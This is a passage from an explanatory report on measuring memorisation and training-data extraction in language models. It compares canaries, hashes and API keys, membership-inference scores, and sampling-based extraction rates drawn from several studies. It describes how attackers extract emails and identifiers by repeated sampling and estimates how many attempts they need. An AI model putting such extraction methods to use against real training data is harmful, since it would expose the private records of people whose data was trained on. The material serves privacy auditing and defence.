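Which model ranks as leaking more can depend on the test, even on the same text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, both trained on the Enron emails. With greedy decoding, Pythia reproduced more of the emails. But when the researchers calculated what an attacker could extract by sampling from each prompt repeatedly, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts. A developer has better grounds for preferring one training recipe if it does better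 with both random and realistic canaries, and on more than one test.

### Whether random canaries represent the worst case

Generic canaries are not necessarily the worst case for memorisation, because the strangest strings are not always the easiest to memorise. Panda and colleagues found that rare tokens were easier to detect than random ones, and Mitchell and colleagues got better results from high-temperature text. A low score on random strings is therefore not an upper bound for real outliers. It is not an upper bound for ordinary passages either, because a model can reproduce those after storing far fewer bits than a random string requires.

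Panda and colleagues note that developers report very little memorisation in their models, yet researchers extract training data from such models. They attribute this conflict to how the sequences are selected. Developers plant canaries that are not necessarily the sequences their model is most likely to memorise, while researchers who attack a model report whatever they manage to extract, which is by definition the most extractable data. They argue that developers who use poorly designed canaries will therefore systematically underestimate leakage.

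Both groups can report their results correctly and still seem to disagree. Suppose a corpus has a billion passages and one in 100,000 is extractable. A developer who tests 1,000 passages at random has a 99% chance of finding none that are extractable, but an attacker has 10,000 extractable passages to look for.

The experiments by Panda and colleagues support only part of their argument, because they tested membership inference and not extraction. Better canaries raised detection more than tenfold on one model, but Hayes and colleagues show that text can be easy to detect and still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 passages that their attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. But even the most extractable of these had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being generated on each attempt, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it. Canaries that are easier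 to detect may therefore not resemble the text that attackers extract.

Random canaries also can't explain every reassuring report. Panda and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 reports as examples of canary testing. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the PaLM 2 team planted canaries, but the Gemini 1.5 team sampled real training passages. Random sampling can also miss the most extractable data, and better canaries wouldn't fix that problem.

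A worst-case canary can also overstate the risk to an ordinary record. Few emails contain a token that appears nowhere else, and even fewer are repeated 100 times, so a worst-case score shouldn't be presented as a typical risk. Worst-case tests are still useful because a developer who promises that no record will leak more than a certain amount needs to test the records most likely to exceed that limit.

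To reassure users about data "like theirs", as Mitchell and colleagues put it, canaries have to match that data in length, repetition and context as well as wording. How close the match is also depends on the user. Canaries modelled on a typical English business email are little help in estimating the risk to the only employee who writes in Welsh.

### Hashes, keys and other identifiers

Some real data look like generic canaries. Web pages and code contain shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses, access keys and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file or message by a fixed formula. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use such strings as canaries, so testers don't have to plant their own. The strings' characters are practically random and their formats are known, so a tester can generate any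 number of controls after a model has finished training. The researchers found tens of thousands of these strings in each of two public training collections, the Pile and Dolma.

For each real identifier, they generated 127 others in the same format and compared the model's losses. These are the AUCs for Pythia 12B:

| Source of the identifiers | Data used in training | Held-back data |
|---|---|---|
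| GitHub (code) | 0.718 | 0.511 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Whole Pile | 0.586 | 0.503 |

This test detected traces of many identifiers from GitHub in the model, but none from StackExchange. Programmers often copy files between projects, so repetition may explain some of the difference. A single rate for "random strings in training data" would describe neither source well.

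Rossi and colleagues then tested whether a model had trained on a whole collection. They combined several membership scores and checked whether the real identifiers ranked unusually high among their controls. With 100 identifiers per collection, the test detected every training set for three Pythia models and OLMo 7B at a significance threshold of 0.01. It gave no false positives in seven tests on held-back data.

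The StackExchange result calls for some caution. It was among the most significant for Pythia 12B, even though no individual score did much better than guessing on StackExchange. Combining the scores may have revealed a signal too weak for any one of them to detect. But none of the seven checks used held-back identifiers from StackExchange alone, and the researchers found that a small mistake in the controls, such as the wrong capitalisation, was enough to cause false positives.

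Wei, Wang and Jia had used the same idea two years earlier on BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model from 2022. They took frequent hashes from StackExchange, counted how often each appeared in the model's training data, and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. One SHA-512 hash appeared only 12 times, yet its loss was ten standard deviations below the average for the random strings. MD5 hashes were strongly detectable only above 100 appearances. Across all hash types, they estimated that reliable detection required about 90 appearances.

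Length explains much of this difference. A SHA-512 hash has 128 characters and an MD5 hash has 32. Averaging the loss over four times as many characters halves its random variation, so the same drop in average loss is twice as many standard deviations. Two SHA-512 hashes were hard to detect even though they appeared many times, because most of the copies were in the same document.

A model's loss on a hash can be ten standard deviations below normal even when the model has almost no chance of writing out the hash. Suppose each character is one token and normally has a loss of 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The average loss over 128 independent characters then has a standard deviation of 0.088 bits, so a result ten standard deviations below normal is still about 3.1 bits per character. At that loss, the probability of sampling the whole hash would be about 1 in 10¹²⁰.

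Models can also memorise an identifier differently from the rest of the record that contains it. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues gave each invented biography a random identifier, along with details such as a birthplace, an occupation and an email address. They found that models memorised the identifiers, occupations and email addresses differently from other details. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model picked out the missing detail almost every time when an attacker knew the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the attacker knew only the name.

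### Outliers that keep the structure of language

Most of the unusual text in training data is not random. An uncommon name usually appears in an ordinary sentence, and a passage in a rare language still has grammar. A model that can predict most of such a text needs to store only the unusual part, so its ability to memorise generic canaries may be a poor guide to how well it memorises this kind of text.

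*Memorisation Cartography* measured memorisation in translation models. It used a million English sentences, each translated into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, for a total of five million pairs. It trained 40 models, each for 100 passes over a random half of the data. A pair's memorisation score was the average probability per target token from models trained on that pair, minus the average from models that weren't.

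Long sentences, sentences with rare words and some slightly wrong translations tended to have higher scores. In one such translation pair, the English sentence is "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change", but the Dutch leaves out the adventure. The average probability was 0.80 with training on this pair and 0.22 without, so the score was 0.58.

Models mostly failed to learn the noisiest pairs, even after 100 passes. In one of these, "She's not a child anymore" is paired with a German sentence meaning "You spoiled the child, Matthew". Scores were usually highest when the source and target partly overlapped, and lower when they overlapped fully or not at all. The lower scores at full overlap are consistent with the copying problem in matched canaries.

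However, the score is a difference between probabilities, so it misses much of what a model stores about improbable text. If training raised the average probability per token from 0.0001 to 0.01, each token would take 6.6 fewer bits to encode, but the score would be only about 0.01. The noisiest pairs may have left traces that exposure or a loss-based membership test could detect.

Natural outliers also stand out in single-language text. The passages that Hayes and colleagues detected most reliably tended to be long and contain distinctive words or tokens unknown to the model. Morris and colleagues found Japanese and Hebrew passages among the most memorised in a mostly English dataset. Together, these findings are better evidence about unusual real text than a score on uniform noise.

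### Whether ordinary text is memorised at a certain rate

A corpus contains many kinds of text, and its overall extraction rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of text of (share of the corpus × extraction rate for that kind)

Generic canaries measure the extraction rate for a kind of text that makes up almost none of ordinary training data. Two models that each reproduce 30% of their canaries could differ widely on ordinary passages, with one reproducing 0.01% of them and the other 5%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the general point that models memorise some training data and not others, and that duplication makes memorisation more likely. The rate for ordinary text therefore depends on how much of the corpus is duplicated, which random strings can't measure.

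To estimate the rate, a tester needs a sample of the text in question and suitable controls. For each passage, Cooper and colleagues compute

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

A passage that outscores all 999 controls has a *p*-value of 0.001. Random strings can't serve as controls for emails, because English is more predictable than random text and almost every email would seem memorised.

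Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues prompted models with the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 real emails from the Enron collection and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. Pythia 2.8B did so for 1.3% of the emails with one greedy attempt. With unlimited sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, an attacker could extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

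The number of attempts needed follows from the probability *q* that one attempt succeeds. For a chance of at least *c* of extracting the text, the attacker needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *c*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

One passage that greedy decoding got wrong had a *q* of 16.2%, so 14 attempts would give an attacker a 90% chance.

These rates may overstate how often a model would reproduce a private email that appears only once, because the Enron collection is public and emails in a thread often quote one another. In a check on unseen emails, the models reproduced far fewer, but these emails came from a spam collection and so weren't closely matched controls.

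*Hubble* provides better controls, because Wei and colleagues decided at random how often each text would appear and held some back entirely. The table gives the AUCs of a simple loss test on their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
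| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Text that appeared once was hard to detect, and the best of four tests scored only 0.58. Detection was very easy when text appeared 64 times. Verbatim memorisation needed more repetition than detection did. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a clear difference in loss appeared at four copies, but verbatim memorisation appeared only at 16.

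Using far more compute for the attack changes this only slightly. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for their attack, but its AUC on their largest model was only 0.553 after one pass through the data. Repeating the data ten times raised the attack's AUC on a smaller model from 0.573 to 0.797.

### How developers test their models

Google's later reports follow the sampling approach of Gemini 1.5 rather than the canaries of PaLM 2. For *VaultGemma* (2025), the developers sampled about a million training passages, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50. They detected memorisation in all the earlier Gemma models, at rates that fell with each generation, but none in VaultGemma, which they trained with differential privacy.

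Unlike canaries, a sample of this kind gives a rate for the corpus itself. Finding nothing in a million randomly chosen passages means the true rate for this test is probably below three in a million. At that rate, a corpus of a billion passages could still contain up to 3,000 extractable ones, and the sample would probably contain few or none of the rarest outliers. VaultGemma's differential privacy also protects the examples the sample missed, though the protection is weaker for text that recurs in many examples.

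The rate also depends on how strictly a match is defined. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones. Neither that report nor *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported any personal information in the memorised outputs. This is reassuring about typical leaks, but it is limited evidence if there are few memorised outputs to inspect. If one passage in 10,000 were memorised, testing a million passages would yield only 100 such outputs.

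### A worked example

Suppose a developer plants 200 generic canaries in the training data 100 times each and another 200 once each. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the model reproduces the next 50 exactly for 30% of the repeated canaries and none of the others. The prompts include tokens unique to each canary, and the model had no chance to copy during training.

The model can store arbitrary strings. For similar strings planted 100 times under the same conditions, the true extraction rate is probably between 24% and 37%. For similar strings planted once, it is probably below 1.5%, which would still allow up to 15,000 extractable strings in a million.

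For a private email that appears once in the training data, the *Hubble* results are more relevant than the 30% figure or the zero. They suggest that a single copy of realistic text usually has only a faint effect on the model. The 30% figure doesn't apply, because the email appears only once and consists of ordinary language. The zero doesn't prove that the email is safe, because the model has far less to store than for a random string. To find out how much this particular model memorises such emails, the developer would need to plant realistic ones in the training data, once each.

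Later training can also change which training data is extractable. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses during training. Late in training, more addresses became extractable after a delay than immediately after the model trained on them, and some that had stopped being extractable became extractable again. An address that can't be extracted from one version of a model may therefore be extractable from the next.

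The model has probably memorised a licence text that appears in 100,000 files, but mainly because the text is predictable and extremely common. The canary results add only that repetition can lead to verbatim recall in this model, and the 30% figure does not estimate the chance that the model has memorised the licence. Even if the model can recall the standard wording, it may not have memorised the copyright holder's name, which differs from file to file.

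*CoRTeC* (2026) shows how much a model's recall can vary within one file. It tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on Adult, a public table of census records whose opening lines appear in many tutorials. Given the column names and the start of the first row, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly. At random positions elsewhere in the file, the model completed none of 25 rows, even with the ten preceding rows in the prompt.

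**An API key**, which gives a program access to a service, is the closest of the three to a generic canary because it is usually random. If programmers have copied the key into 100 files, the canary result shows that a model could realistically memorise it, but not that the key has a 30% chance of extraction. A key of 40 random letters and digits carries about 238 bits, roughly a quarter as many as the canary's 50 tokens, which should make it easier to store. But thousands of other keys may follow the same words, such as "api_key =", and then a prompt with only those words can't single out one key.

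If the key appears once, the zero result is some evidence that verbatim extraction is unlikely, but results might differ for shorter strings. In a similar case in the *CoRTeC* test, the model had to supply a nearly unique number given the other 14 values in its row. It failed in all 25 attempts, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. Even a much smaller risk would be a good reason to revoke a working key.
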